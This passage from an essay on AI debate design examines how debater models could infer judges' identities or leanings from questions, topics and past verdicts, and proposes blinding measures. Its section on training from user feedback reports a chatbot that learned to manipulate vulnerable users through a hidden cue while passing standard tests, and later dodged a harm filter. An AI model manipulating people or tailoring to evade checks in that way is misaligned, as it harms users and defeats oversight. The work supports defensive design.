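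A single short question therefore reveals less style, and rewriting it probably prevents less harm than the largest figures suggest. But short messages can still reveal who wrote them when there are few candidates. Khan and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 of 0.768 on the original online reviews, higher than on the longer blog posts, with only nine writers to choose from. The reviewers may have been easy to tell apart partly because they reviewed different places. Judges who keep returning to their own interests would be easier to identify for the same reason.

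A more serious limitation is that most of these tests used attackers that had never been trained on rewritten text. Wang and Luo kept the settings fitted to the original reviews, and Malik and Awan trained their systems only on original writing. An attacker may fail on rewritten text because the rewriting removed the clues, or because it changed them into a form the attacker wasn't trained to recognise. For example, after rewriting, a judge who often writes "surely" might have more questions that begin "Is it not the case that" than other judges do. An attacker trained on the originals would miss this pattern, but one trained on rewrites could learn it.

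Khan and colleagues tested this on the online reviews. When they retrained the classifier on rewritten text, its F1 score was about 0.35, compared with 0.21 without retraining. Rewriting still cut the classifier's performance on the original text by more than half, but the test without retraining had made the protection look considerably better than it was. A debater that learns from debates with rewritten messages gets this training automatically, so the higher figure is more realistic. Designers need to test with an adapted adversary, one trained on blinded messages, to see what such a debater could learn.

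### Checking that the question is still the same

The more a rewrite hides about the judge, the more likely it is to change the question's meaning. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well each rewrite preserved the original meaning, with 1 as a perfect score. Over three rounds of SEAL, the share of traits guessed correctly fell from 39.1% to 26.3%, but the meaning score also fell, from 0.831 to 0.665. Readability stayed above 0.99 throughout, so a rewrite can read well even when it has changed the meaning.

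Small changes to a question can affect the outcome of a debate. If the rewriter dropped "do not use averages" from the question about rubbish fees, a debater could answer with an average and seem to have responded fully. The judge might then blame the debater for evading the question, and the verdict would depend on the rewriter's mistake.

Automatic checks catch some of these errors. The simplest compares embeddings of the two versions. Wang and Luo's heavily rewritten reviews scored 0.993 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. But Khan and colleagues warn that similarity can stay high even when a rewrite loses names or specialist terms, and a missing "not" might change the score just as little. A stricter check is to have a model list every claim, request and condition in each version and compare the two lists. For the rubbish question, both lists should include figures,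 who would pay more, and the ban on averages.

The judge can check each rewrite against what they meant, which no model can do. The platform could show the judge each rewrite and release it only with their approval. The judge in the example might notice that the rewrite treats pensioners as people on low incomes. If the judge's mother has a comfortable pension and the judge was asking about two separate groups, a debater could answer the rewritten question correctly without answering what the judge asked.

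Having the judge approve each rewrite takes time, and it can bring back the clues that rewriting removed. If judges can edit the rewrite, they will put their own words back in, so the edited version has to go through the rewriter again. Letting judges choose from several rewrites is also risky, because they may prefer the one that sounds most like them, and a choice among four versions can carry up to two bits of information. It is safer to show one version and let the judge accept it or say what is wrong with it, for instance that it left out a condition or made a doubt sound like an objection. The rewriter can then try again, without the debaters seeing the judge's comments or the number of attempts.

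Judges should check only whether a rewrite keeps their meaning, and a test adversary should check whether any of their style remains. In Li and colleagues' study, 24 students compared pairs of rewrites and chose the one that sounded more like the original writer. They agreed only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also tend not to notice their own habits, so a judge who doesn't know that "proper figures" sounds British won't object if the rewrite keeps it.

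Some questions will fail more than once, usually because the identifying detail is part of what the judge wants to know. A judge who asks how a policy would affect families like their own can't get a useful answer without describing the family. The platform can then offer the menu of fixed requests or let the judge withdraw the question. It can also let the judge knowingly reveal the detail, if a useful answer matters more to the verdict than hiding it from the debaters.

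## What the judge's choice of topics and questions gives away

Rewriting has to preserve the meaning of a judge's question, which is why it removed hardly any of the content information from Wang and Luo's reviews. Suppose a debate is about closing a shopping street to cars. One judge asks how the shops would receive deliveries, doubts the air-quality figures and never mentions cyclists. Another asks only about cyclists' safety. A debater could guess both judges' leanings even from neutral paraphrases.

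The topic can hint at who the judge is before the judge writes anything, because judges may choose their own topics or a platform may assign topics based on what each judge knows. Once the debate starts, the judge's questions show what they care about, what they doubt and what they pass over.

### Topics the judge chooses

If judges pick which debates to judge, the topic is the first thing a debater learns about them. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), a study of thousands of conversations between people and chatbots, reports that the topics people freely choose often vary with their backgrounds. For example, younger users were more likely to talk about looking for a job, and people living in Europe and the Americas about animals or pets.

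People's writing can also reveal their politics, even when the topic isn't political. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected writing by 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in a forum for supporters of one party. Two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, guessed the writer's party from each text. A text was everything a person had written in one Debate.org debate, or all their sampled comments in one Reddit forum other than the two partisan ones.

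From a single text, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where random guessing would score 0.5. Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534, respectively. If GPT-4o's errors fell evenly on both parties, an F1 score of 0.647 would mean it was right about 65% of the time. In a pool where 60% of judges lean left, that is only about five percentage points better than guessing "left" every time.

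The models could infer more about a person from several texts than from one. They rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues took a majority vote of the most confident guesses about each person. On non-political texts, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.619 to 0.685 on Debate.org and from 0.606 to 0.799 on Reddit. The gain may have been larger on Reddit because that sample had about 23 texts per person, compared with about six for Debate.org. A judge who keeps one identifier through dozens of debates would be exposed in the same way as the Reddit users.

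The confidence ratings would also be useful to a debater. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were close to chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A debater with such ratings can tailor its case only when it is fairly sure of the judge's type, and avoid most of the penalty for appealing to the wrong one.

Some topics revealed far more than others. On Debate.org, writing about religion was almost as revealing as writing about politics (0.742 compared with 0.750), followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. Blocking loaded words would not remove these clues, because GPT-4o was also confident about texts containing terms that both parties used equally often, such as "minimum wage". It seems to have relied on how people used the words.

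Both models date from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But the test was in some ways easier than guessing a judge's politics. People who announce their party, or who are popular among its supporters, probably have clearer views than the average judge. They were also stating opinions, while a judge mostly asks questions.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a single conversation reveals little about most other traits. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model released in 2026, about 7,500 real conversations and asked it to guess seven facts about each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them: gender (58.6 out of 100, compared with 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4, compared with 58.9). On education it scored 33.0, compared with 59.7 for always guessing the most common level. The seven facts didn't include politics, so the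 result doesn't contradict Lee's. But a debater that meets an unknown judge once has about as much information as Kimi did.

### Topics assigned by expertise

A platform has good reason to assign a debate about radiotherapy to a judge who understands radiotherapy. But a debater that knows who is in the pool can use the topic to infer who is judging. If the pool contains only one cancer specialist, the topic identifies the judge, even if the judge didn't choose it and hasn't written anything.

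Academic conferences have the same problem, because they match papers to reviewers partly by comparing each paper with the reviewers' publications. According to *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023), conferences are reluctant to release data about who reviewed what, even without names, because authors might work out who their reviewers were. Reviewers make the same kind of inference about authors. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) reports that when reviewers at a software engineering conference explained their guesses about who had written a paper, they cited its topic 75 times and direct giveaways, such as a reference to the authors' earlier work, 31 times. But at committee meetings, members said they had been sure that a colleague had written a paper and had turned out to be wrong.

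Conferences can make it harder to infer who reviewed a paper by assigning reviewers partly at random. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) proposes capping the probability that any one reviewer gets any one paper. The cap is mainly meant to stop dishonest reviewers from getting a paper they want to help or harm, but it also prevents anyone from identifying a reviewer with certainty from the assignment.

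Suppose four judges could handle the radiotherapy question, and the platform rates their suitability at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If it always picks the best judge, suitability is 0.9, but a debater that knows the ratings can identify the judge. If each judge's chance of selection is capped at 50%, the platform chooses between the best two with equal probability. Average suitability falls to 0.85, and the debater needs one more bit of information to identify the judge. With a cap of 25%, all four judges are equally likely, average suitability falls to 0.70, and the debater needs two more bits.

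The cap protects the judge's name but may not protect their type, because all four candidates could be hospital doctors with similar opinions about private medicine. To hide the type too, the designers need candidates with the same mix of opinions for every topic.

The organizers can also draw the judge at random from the whole pool, whatever the topic. Every type of judge is then equally likely to get every topic, so the topic has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and debaters can learn nothing about the judge from it. However, many judges will have to decide questions they know little about, and debaters will use more of their words on background. Judges may also be less attentive to a subject they would never have chosen.

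Assigning topics at random doesn't stop judges from revealing themselves in the questions they write. If questions follow the pattern that Lee and colleagues found in opinions, a judge who asks about religion will reveal more than one who asks about sport. Designers could let judges write freely on topics that reveal less and use stricter measures on the others.

### Questions asked during the debate

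Lawyers have long tried to predict a judge's vote from the judge's questions, and the US Supreme Court's large record of cases can be used to test whether they can. The justices question each side's lawyers in turn before voting. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2023) covers nearly 1,400 cases argued between 1998 and 2015. On average, a justice asked 7.7 questions of the side they later voted against and 5.7 of the side they voted for. Questions to the losing side were also slightly longer. A justice who asked a side its first question later voted for that side only about 40% of the time.

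Dickinson then trained a separate model for each justice on the number, timing, tone and wording of their questions. Together, the models correctly predicted 73% of votes. The simple rule of always predicting a win for the side that had brought the appeal would have been right 61% of the time. No single kind of evidence was much use alone. Wording predicted 64% of votes and the number of questions 58%. Accuracy varied widely between justices, from 87% for William Rehnquist to 52% for Sonia Sotomayor, whose model did worse than the simple rule.

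Some of these clues depend on knowing who is asking. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked "would you clarify one thing", she tended to vote against the lawyer she was addressing, but "may I ask you to clarify" was a good sign for the lawyer. Elena Kagan's "let me make sure I understand" was also a good sign. A debater that doesn't know its judge can't look up what a phrase usually signals from that person, and a rewriter would probably turn both of Ginsburg's phrases into the same request. But rewriting doesn't hide how many questions each side has to answer.

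Designers can hide that by asking both debaters every question. Each debater would then use some of its words on questions meant for its opponent, and a few questions, such as one about a quotation that only one side used, would make little sense to the other.

A judge's topics and questions probably reveal less about the judge in a debate than in court. Dickinson's models learned from hundreds of cases per justice, and justices ask some questions to influence their colleagues, which a judge sitting alone has no reason to do. Some of what a judge reveals is also useful, because an honest debater that notices the judge's doubt can answer it.

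Many questions also follow from the case and reveal little about the person asking. In Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), models received the facts of a Supreme Court case, the argument so far and the name of the justice due to speak next, and wrote that justice's next question. When people compared the results for realism, questions from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 41.1% for the justices' actual remarks, though some of those remarks were about procedure and were easier to beat.

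The researchers also had each system write questions for all nine justices three times. The questions from five of the eight systems touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real arguments. If a model can predict a question from the case alone, most judges might have asked it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is weak evidence of who the judge is.

The study gives only weak evidence that questions are specific to one justice. Adding a description of the justice's philosophy and politics to the instructions did not noticeably change how hostile the questions were. GPT-4o wrote more neutral questions as John Roberts than as Samuel Alito, which matches earlier findings about the two men. But the real justices asked a wider range of question types than any of the systems, and the researchers didn't test whether a reader could tell which justice had asked a given question.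 A debater would learn most about the judge from the questions that a simulator fails to predict.

Unusual details can even identify a person by name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 338 users of the forum Hacker News after removing names and other direct identifiers from their profiles. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. The researchers also tested the agents on interviews with scientists about their work with AI. Of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agents named nine apparently correctly and two wrongly. The researchers could check these names only by hand, so they are unsure of the exact rate.

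Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people, because all of them had linked their accounts to their real names. They had also left long comment histories, while a judge may write only three questions. The scientists are a more worrying comparison, because each had said enough in one interview to be identified. A judge who asks whether a finding holds for "the patients in our 2019 trial" may reveal as much in one sentence, at least to a debater that can search the web. Telling judges not to mention their own work is easy and prevents the worst of these leaks.

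### Whether models act on clues nobody stated

A debater may be able to infer a judge's politics without using that information. The best evidence on whether debaters would use it comes from studies of ordinary chatbots, in which researchers plant clues about the user in a conversation and check whether the chatbot's later answers change.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) used matched pairs of conversations written by GPT-4o. The two conversations in each pair covered the same subjects, but one contained clues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of celebrating Kwanzaa, where the other had neutral details. Neither named the group, and both ended with a request for five film recommendations.

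The researchers tested five fairly small models on nine kinds of clue, with 50 pairs for each. Three models changed their recommendations significantly for seven kinds, Mistral-7B for six and Qwen3-8B for four. Clues suggesting a Black user or a child affected all five models, while clues suggesting a White user affected none. When a conversation contained clues to two traits, the change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. A debater may therefore gain less from each further clue than a simple sum would suggest.

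They also examined the numbers a model computes as it reads. The more the clues had altered these numbers, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the part of the signal linked to a race from Qwen3-8B reduced the share of recommended films associated with that race by 9 to 13 percentage points. By another measure, removing a signal worked up to nine times better than telling the model to ignore demographics. But the targeted kind of content fell significantly in only seven of 18 tests across three models.

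Designers who control a debater's weights could try the same technique on it, but if the debater keeps training to win, it might learn to encode the same information differently. The designers would also have to find the signal for each trait separately, and nobody has shown that this works for political outlook.

Yan, Wu and Le can't tell whether the models had inferred anything about the user or were just continuing the subject. The results of Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that the subject matters more. They had models give salary advice after unrelated conversations. Gemma's salary figures for two users differed by about $1,680 on average when the users had talked about different topics, whether or not they belonged to the same demographic group, and by about $1,500 when they had talked about the same topic. Some topics had surprising effects, such as higher salary advice after a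 chat about luxury travel.

A debater could therefore adapt to a judge without inferring who the judge is. A test adversary that tries to guess the judge's traits would miss this, because the debater may not have made any such guess.

Two studies from January 2026 add to the doubt about whether models respond to the person. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) signalled a user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement, then asked for medical, legal or salary advice. Different signals of the same race changed the advice in ways that correlated at only about 0.66 on average, although the changes should have been much the same if models responded to race itself. The same kind of signal changed the advice almost identically for Black and White users, with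 a correlation of 0.98. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of signal in seven models and found stronger agreement between signals overall, but the choice of signal still changed which groups appeared to get different treatment. Highly explicit signals had larger effects than implicit ones.

This is partly good news for blinding, because withholding a judge's profile removes the kind of clue that models react to most. But we can learn little about how debaters would use a judge's questions from an experiment that gives them a written profile, so designers have to test each channel with the kind of clue it actually carries.

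Politics may be different. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six commercial systems. Simulated users revealed their politics through small talk, then asked for the system's view on an issue. On abortion, GPT leaned towards the user's apparent view, Grok did so only for conservatives, and Gemma refused to take a position for anyone. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same answer. All six agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so they could adapt but held back on some subjects. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also found that ChatGPT fitted its answers to political views that users had only implied.

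Timoneda also tested whether an inference carries over to a new subject. After the abortion conversations, the simulated users asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned before, and Grok still adapted its answer to the user's politics. This is better evidence of tailoring than a changed answer on the original subject, because a debater that talks about pensioners when the judge asks about them is only answering the question. If it then changes its tone on crime as well, it is probably using what it has inferred about the judge.

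None of these systems was rewarded for persuading the user. A debater in training is rewarded for persuading the judge, so it has less reason to avoid tailoring its arguments to the judge's views, though an assigned side would stop it from simply agreeing with them.

### Pooling questions and sharing question banks

Designers can also let judges' questions reach the debaters but hide who asked them. In a pooled design, several judges submit questions, and the platform merges duplicates and gives the debaters a single shuffled list.

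In the earlier pool, 60% of judges lean left. Suppose a question is as strong a clue as the phrase in that example, so that 69% of the judges who ask it lean left, compared with 57% of those who don't. Five judges send in questions, only one of them asks this one, and the platform draws one of the five to decide the debate without telling the debater which. The debater's best estimate of the chance that the deciding judge leans left is the average over the five, about 59%, which is almost the same as the 60% it started with.

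Pooling protects less when the judges think alike. If all five had asked the question, and the platform showed how many had, the estimate would be back at 69%, so the platform should hide the count when it merges duplicate questions. Pooling also offers little protection if all five judges vote on the verdict, because the list then describes the panel the debaters need to persuade.

This arrangement mainly disadvantages the judge who decides. If each of the five judges sends two questions and a debater has 150 words to reply, it has 15 words for each answer. The deciding judge may get 15 words on the point that troubles them and 120 on points the others raised. Follow-up questions also take longer, because the platform has to wait for all five judges before it can send the next list. The designers also need five people to read each debate instead of one.

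A shared question bank avoids the waiting. Before any debates, many judges write questions about a topic, and the platform edits them into one list for later judges to choose from. Unlike a menu of general requests, the bank can contain specific questions, such as how shops on a closed street would receive deliveries. But more specific choices reveal more. Each pick from a bank of 32 questions can reveal up to five bits of information, and a judge who always picks the questions about small businesses still shows an interest in them.

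The platform could make these choices less revealing by replacing some of them at random, but judges would lose many of the questions they wanted to ask, and debaters would still learn almost as much. Suppose that 30% of left-leaning judges and 20% of right-leaning ones would pick a certain question from a bank of ten. If the platform replaces half of all picks with random ones, debaters see that question from 20% of left-leaning judges and 15% of right-leaning ones. If debaters start with a 60% probability that the judge leans left, seeing the question raises it to 67%, compared with 69% without the replacements.

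Giving the debaters the same set of questions in every debate on a topic is safer, but the judge then has no say in them, so the set has to be good. Models could help write it. The moot-court systems touched on most of the issues that real justices raised, but even the best system fully covered only 41% of them, and the systems relied heavily on one or two types of question. A set written by models alone would therefore leave many judges with a doubt that nobody had addressed.

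Designers can address some of those doubts by letting the judge ask one question of their own, after the debaters have answered the standard set and before the last speeches. The question may reveal a good deal about the judge, but each debater will have only one speech left in which to use that information. However, the judge can't follow up if the answer is evasive.

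## What past verdicts reveal

Even a judge who asks no questions has to pick a winner, and each verdict is evidence about the judge. That evidence can help the debaters only in later debates.

A platform may include past verdicts in the debater's input, perhaps as examples of how judges decide. This can also happen by accident, if one judge settles ten questions in a session and nobody clears the conversation between questions. A debater with a memory can compile a similar record if it can link verdicts from the same judge, for example by a permanent judge number. In training, verdicts affect debaters even if they never read them, because the verdicts serve as the reward used to adjust the debaters' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave.

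### How many verdicts identify a type

Suppose a pool of judges, half type A and half type B, decides debates about whether the government should regulate various products. Type A judges side with regulation 70% of the time, and type B judges 40%. When a judge sides with regulation, the odds that the judge is type A rise by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75. When a judge sides against it, those odds halve, because type A judges side against regulation 30% of the time and type B judges 60%.

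A typical type A judge favours regulation in seven debates out of ten. If a debater starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the judge is type A, seeing those ten verdicts changes the odds to 1.75⁷ × 0.5³, or about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the average evidence per verdict from a type A judge:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.392 − 0.208 = 0.184 nats

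A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. 0.184 nats is about 0.27 bits, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.184 gives 16 verdicts. For a type B judge, the same calculation gives 15.

Designers could make the record less reliable by flipping each reported verdict with a probability of 20%. Debaters would then see type A judges side with regulation 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and type B judges 44% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). The average evidence per verdict falls to

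0.62 × ln(0.62/0.44) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.56) ≈ 0.065 nats,

so the debater needs about 45 verdicts to reach 95%.

Actual records vary, so the table shows how often a debater would guess a judge's type correctly, averaged over all the records the judges might produce.

| Verdicts seen | Accurate record | 20% of verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 59% |
| 5 | 76% | 66% |
| 16 | 89% | 77% |
| 45 | 98% | 89% |

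After 16 accurate verdicts, the guess is right 89% of the time rather than 95%, because some type A judges happen to vote like type B judges, and vice versa.

A real debater would often learn more slowly than this, because the calculation assumes that the debater knows the 70% and 40% figures and that the verdicts are independent. Ten debates about the same product are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to ten. The debater also learns little from a verdict when one side argued much better than the other. For example, if the debater arguing against regulation barely replied, most judges of either type would have sided with regulation.

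However, a single verdict can be enough to infer what a judge believes when the judge's beliefs almost settle the outcome. Carro's team planted true or false beliefs in an AI judge. If a debater initially thought the judge's belief on a topic was equally likely to be true or false, seeing one correct verdict on that topic would make it about 92% sure that the belief was true.

### What noise costs in training

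Flipping verdicts does much more harm if the flipped verdicts also serve as the reward. An argument that wins a share *w* of its debates then earns a reward 0.2 + 0.6*w* of the time. Winning 60% of debates earns a reward in 56% of them, while winning 50% still earns a reward in 50%, so a ten-point advantage shrinks to six points.

When noise shrinks a difference to 0.6 of its size, a debater needs about 2.8 times as many debates (1/0.6²) to learn it. A comparison that took 20,000 debates would take about 55,000. The number of verdicts needed to identify a judge's type rose by the same factor, from 16 to 45. Noise therefore slows the debater's learning about good arguments as much as its learning about the judge.

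Flipping some verdicts also leaves the ranking of arguments unchanged, so a debater trained for long enough will still learn to tailor its arguments to the judge if tailoring wins. Designers would do better to train on the true verdicts and flip only the ones that debaters read. If debaters don't need to read verdicts, leaving them out is simpler and safer.

### Telling judges apart by their scores

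Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, tried to tell from real scores whether a person or an AI model had judged a set of texts. Their detector used the scores and the texts but no written comments. It measured features of each text, such as length, readability and style, and learned how the two kinds of judge respond to them. AI judges, for example, tend to favour longer and more complex texts.

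One of their four datasets, HelpSteer3, contains choices between two chatbot answers. The detector reached an F1 score of 63.9% from a single choice and 85.0% from a group of 16. We would expect this improvement from adding up weak clues, as in the example of types A and B.

Sets of several scores revealed far more about the judge than single scores did. People and models combine ratings differently, and a detector can recognize the pattern without knowing what they were rating. On reviews for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, the detector's F1 score was 97.2% when it saw all five of a reviewer's ratings for each paper and 72.3% when it saw only one. A standard text classifier that saw only the scores reached 98.1% on HelpSteer2, where judges rate several qualities of each answer, but only 50.9%, about as good as guessing, on HelpSteer3, where they give one score per comparison.

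A verdict is hard to interpret without the debate transcript. Withholding transcripts would therefore make a list of past winners much less useful, but a debater with a memory already knows what it argued in its own debates.

Li and colleagues compared people with machines, which probably differ more than two groups of human judges do. I expect the same trends between groups of human judges, but with lower scores throughout. Even human and AI judges became harder to tell apart when the researchers mixed judgments from more models. The detector's score fell from 99.8% to 66.9% on HelpSteer2, though it fell much less on the conference reviews. Larger models and those that people preferred in public comparisons were also harder to tell from human judges.

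### Working out what a judge likes

To work out how to win, a debater needs to know the judge's preferences, not just that the judge is human. Researchers who want chatbots to suit individual users have developed efficient ways to learn a person's preferences.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people weigh the same few qualities differently. They score an answer *y* to a prompt *x* for person *i* as

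r_i(x, y) = λ_i¹ φ¹(x, y) + λ_i² φ²(x, y) + … + λ_iᴶ φᴶ(x, y)

Each φ measures a quality of the answer, and each λ is the weight this person gives that quality. The bigger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher one. Learning the qualities is the slow part and takes choices from many people. After that, the system needs to estimate only a handful of weights for each new person. On a dataset of opinions from around the world, using more than about six qualities brought little improvement.

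Suppose the qualities are brevity and detail, and a new judge picks a short answer over a detailed one. The system raises its estimate of the weight this judge puts on brevity and lowers its estimate of the weight on detail. It then shows the judge the pair of answers for which its prediction is least certain. Fifteen choices between pairs selected this way provided as much information as more than 40 choices between random pairs.

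To test this on people, the researchers asked 28 volunteers to make 30 choices each. The system estimated each volunteer's tastes from the first 15. In the other 15, the volunteers compared a standard answer from GPT-4o with a version adapted to those estimates, without knowing which was which. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The study had no version adapted to someone else's tastes, so some of that preference may have come from the extra rewriting rather than the match to their own tastes.

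With simulated users, most of the benefit came from the first few choices. The adapted answers beat unadapted ones 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Choices were also more useful to the system than people's own descriptions of what they wanted. On the dataset of worldwide opinions, answers based on participants' written instructions won 61.9% of comparisons, while five choices raised this to 76.7%. An AI model made both the choices and the comparisons in that test, so the gap may be a different size for people. Still, if a platform withholds a judge's profile but reveals five of the judge's verdicts, debaters may learn more from the verdicts than they would have from the profile.

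Debaters would find this harder than the chatbot system did. A verdict on a whole debate reflects many differences between the two sides, and a debater controls only its own speeches. If it knew the same judge was deciding two debates, it could still experiment, for example by opening with statistics in one and a personal story in the other. The qualities in the volunteer study were matters of style, such as formality and length. Inferring a judge's opinions about taxation may require different measures and more verdicts.

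Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently developed the same kind of model, which adapted well to a new user from 30 ranked pairs of answers. Learning the shared qualities required data showing which choices came from the same person, but an arbitrary number for each person was enough. Replacing judges' names with permanent numbers would therefore not prevent this kind of analysis.

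Showing a record to a language model was much less effective, at least with older models. When Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten of a user's choices and asked them to predict another, neither did better than chance. The specialized model was right about 70% of the time with the same ten choices. The simulated users had odd tastes, such as a random liking or dislike for adverbs, which a language model couldn't guess from what it had learned about real people. Current models might also do better, and a debater that can run programs could fit a statistical model to the record instead of trying to spot the pattern by reading.

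### When the verdict is the reward

A debater can learn during training to treat judges differently, even if it keeps no record of them, as long as some cue in its input appears more often with one type of judge than another. Training then reinforces whatever behavior wins when the cue is present and, separately, whatever wins when it is absent.

In the clearest demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the users described a problem such as gambling or drug use to a chatbot therapist. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a vulnerable minority rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged the habit. The chatbot received a short profile of each user's character, for instance that the person was gullible or made their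 own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the model before training. Those tests didn't contain the profiles that triggered the behaviour.

The researchers then worried that the word "gullible" made vulnerable users too easy to identify, so they replaced it with a favourite colour. Vulnerable users' profiles now mentioned red items, such as a lucky armband, while other users' profiles mentioned a blue stress ball or painting blue seascapes. Half the users were vulnerable in this version. The chatbot learned to treat red as a sign of a vulnerable user, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described users as gullible. The researchers suggest that being told a user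 is gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

Early in training, the chatbot occasionally encouraged a bad habit by chance. These replies earned high ratings when the user's profile mentioned red and low ratings when it mentioned blue, so training made them more likely for red and less likely for blue. After enough repetitions, the colour determined the reply, although nothing about red makes a person easier to manipulate and nobody had told the model what the colour meant.

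An equally harmless detail could reveal a judge's type in debate. Suppose a platform recruits judges through two agencies, and debates judged by people from the first get even numbers while the rest get odd numbers. If 80% of the first agency's judges are type A and 80% of the second's are type B, the debate number is a strong clue to the judge's type. In the earlier example with arguments X, Y and Z, a debater facing an evenly split pool did best with the neutral argument Z, which won 57% of debates. Using X in even-numbered debates would win 64% of them, and using Y in odd-numbered ones would win 61%. The debater's average win rate would rise to 62.5%, so training would favour using the debate number even without any understanding of why it worked.

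Someone checking the debater's input for personal information would probably leave in the debate number, which can hint at the type of judge if one type gets even numbers more often than another. The remedy is to remove every detail the debater doesn't need and assign the rest at random.

A chatbot can also find the cue in conversation. In another version, Williams and colleagues gave the two kinds of user identical opening messages and no profiles, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It still learned to do so, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. The researchers expect these percentages to depend on how common vulnerable users are, since a model that is unsure of a user's type does best to rely on the base rate.

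These results support blinding in training. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on the whole group. They add that this protection disappears when the raters chat with the model themselves, as judges do when they question debaters.

The experiment may make targeting look easier than it would be in debate. The simulated users followed their type's script, so they were more predictable than real judges, and no opponent was there to object. But the model was small and is now old. A more capable debater might find subtler cues and need fewer examples to learn what they mean.

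Catching the behaviour afterwards may not solve the problem either. The researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Designers who penalize obvious flattery of a judge could likewise end up with a debater that tailors its case in ways the penalty doesn't cover.

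### France's ban on profiling judges

Courts face a version of the same problem, because lawyers can study a judge's past rulings before arguing a case. A 2019 French law bans reusing judges' identities with the "purpose or effect" of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they work, according to JURIST's *New France law bans use of analytics to determine judge behavior* (2019). Offenders face up to five years in prison.

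Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) describes France as the first country to explicitly ban research on judges. A machine-learning comparison of judges in asylum cases, which found large differences between them, helped prompt the ban. The article calls the law far too broad because it also covers traditional legal scholarship about how a particular judge reasons.

The law left judges' names on published rulings but banned using them to profile judges. Six years later, a working group of judges, court officials and law professors reviewed the law in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). The report found that legal publishers and technology companies were obeying the ban. But it also described profiling as technologically trivial and noted that nobody was really checking for it. Anyone could do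 it online, including foreign groups trying to cause trouble. Many of the people the group interviewed feared that profiling would let litigants shop for a favourable court or put pressure on judges.

The group recommended almost unanimously that courts remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers before publishing rulings. Publishers, companies and researchers who need fuller versions could get them under an agreement that sets out permitted uses. The group would also keep the ban on profiling. It warned that software can sometimes identify people from writing style and the facts of a case even after their names are removed.

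Telling a debater not to profile its judge resembles the 2019 French law, since the debater still has the information and someone has to check whether it complies. Removing the link between judge and verdict resembles the 2025 proposal. Debate designers have an advantage over the French state because they control everything a debater reads, whereas anyone can read published rulings. That advantage is smaller in training, because rewards, whatever their purpose, teach a debater what judges like, and designers can't withhold rewards without ending the training.

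The objection to the French law also applies to debate. Designers have to make the comparison that France banned to find out whether some judges always favour the first speaker, or whether two groups of judges reach opposite verdicts on the same arguments. They therefore need to keep a record linking verdicts to judges for their own checks, and store it where debaters can't reach it, much as the working group proposed separate access for professionals.

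### Breaking the link between verdicts

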